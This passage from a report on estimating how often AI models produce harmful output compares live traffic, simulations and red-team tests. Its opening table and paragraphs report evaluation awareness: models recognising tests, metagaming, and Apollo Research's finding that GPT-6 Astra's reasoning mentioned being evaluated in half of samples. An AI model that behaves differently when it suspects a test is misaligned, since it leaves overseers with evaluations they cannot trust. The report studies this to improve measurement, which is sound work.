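| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none detected in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Most tests were recognizable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many live conversations mistaken for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the live ones on every measure, so using real prompts seems to avoid most of this problem.

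A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The team's monitors also scored how much metagaming influenced the model's behaviour, and the scores were far higher in alignment tests than in live or simulated traffic. The study did not measure how much this influence changed the harm rate, so a developer cannot use these percentages to correct a red-team result.

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A combined estimate that relied on such tests could be far too low even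 if its margin of error were small.

### Estimates published since the study

OpenAI's later system cards report both kinds of evidence but do not combine them. The card for GPT-5.6 gives scores on challenging prompts in one section and simulation forecasts in the next. On the challenging prompts, the new models performed much like earlier ones except on gore, where they did worse. In the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the only statistically significant changes were in sexual content, which rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and in mental health, where the rate fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The card does not estimate how the worse gore score would affect how often the models produce gore in production.

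According to the same card, OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the live rates because it had changed its simulation so much since that model. To learn whether red-team data improve an estimate, a developer would have to keep the judge, the categories and the test environment fixed until the live results arrive.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a simulation forecast for its staff's use of the coding product Codex, but none for disallowed content in ChatGPT. In the simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier work on 120,000 Codex tasks suggests that such forecasts can be realistic. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4's responses to its own tasks, with another model imitating the tools, the misbehaviour rates were close to those in real use.

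No laboratory or outside evaluator appears to have published a formally combined estimate by early December 2026. The need for one is clearest for rare harm. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on red-teaming for such cases. But Eshra and colleagues write that automated red-teaming finds severe failures without showing how probable they are under any fixed distribution of prompts.

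For future work, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sampling and correcting for the skew later. This would still base the estimate on real users' prompts, as in designs that use red-team results only to guide labelling. The researchers warn that this method would still miss failures that arise from a new model's abilities if no old conversation calls for those abilities. Red-teamers can test for such failures before release, but their share of live traffic remains unknown until people start using the model.
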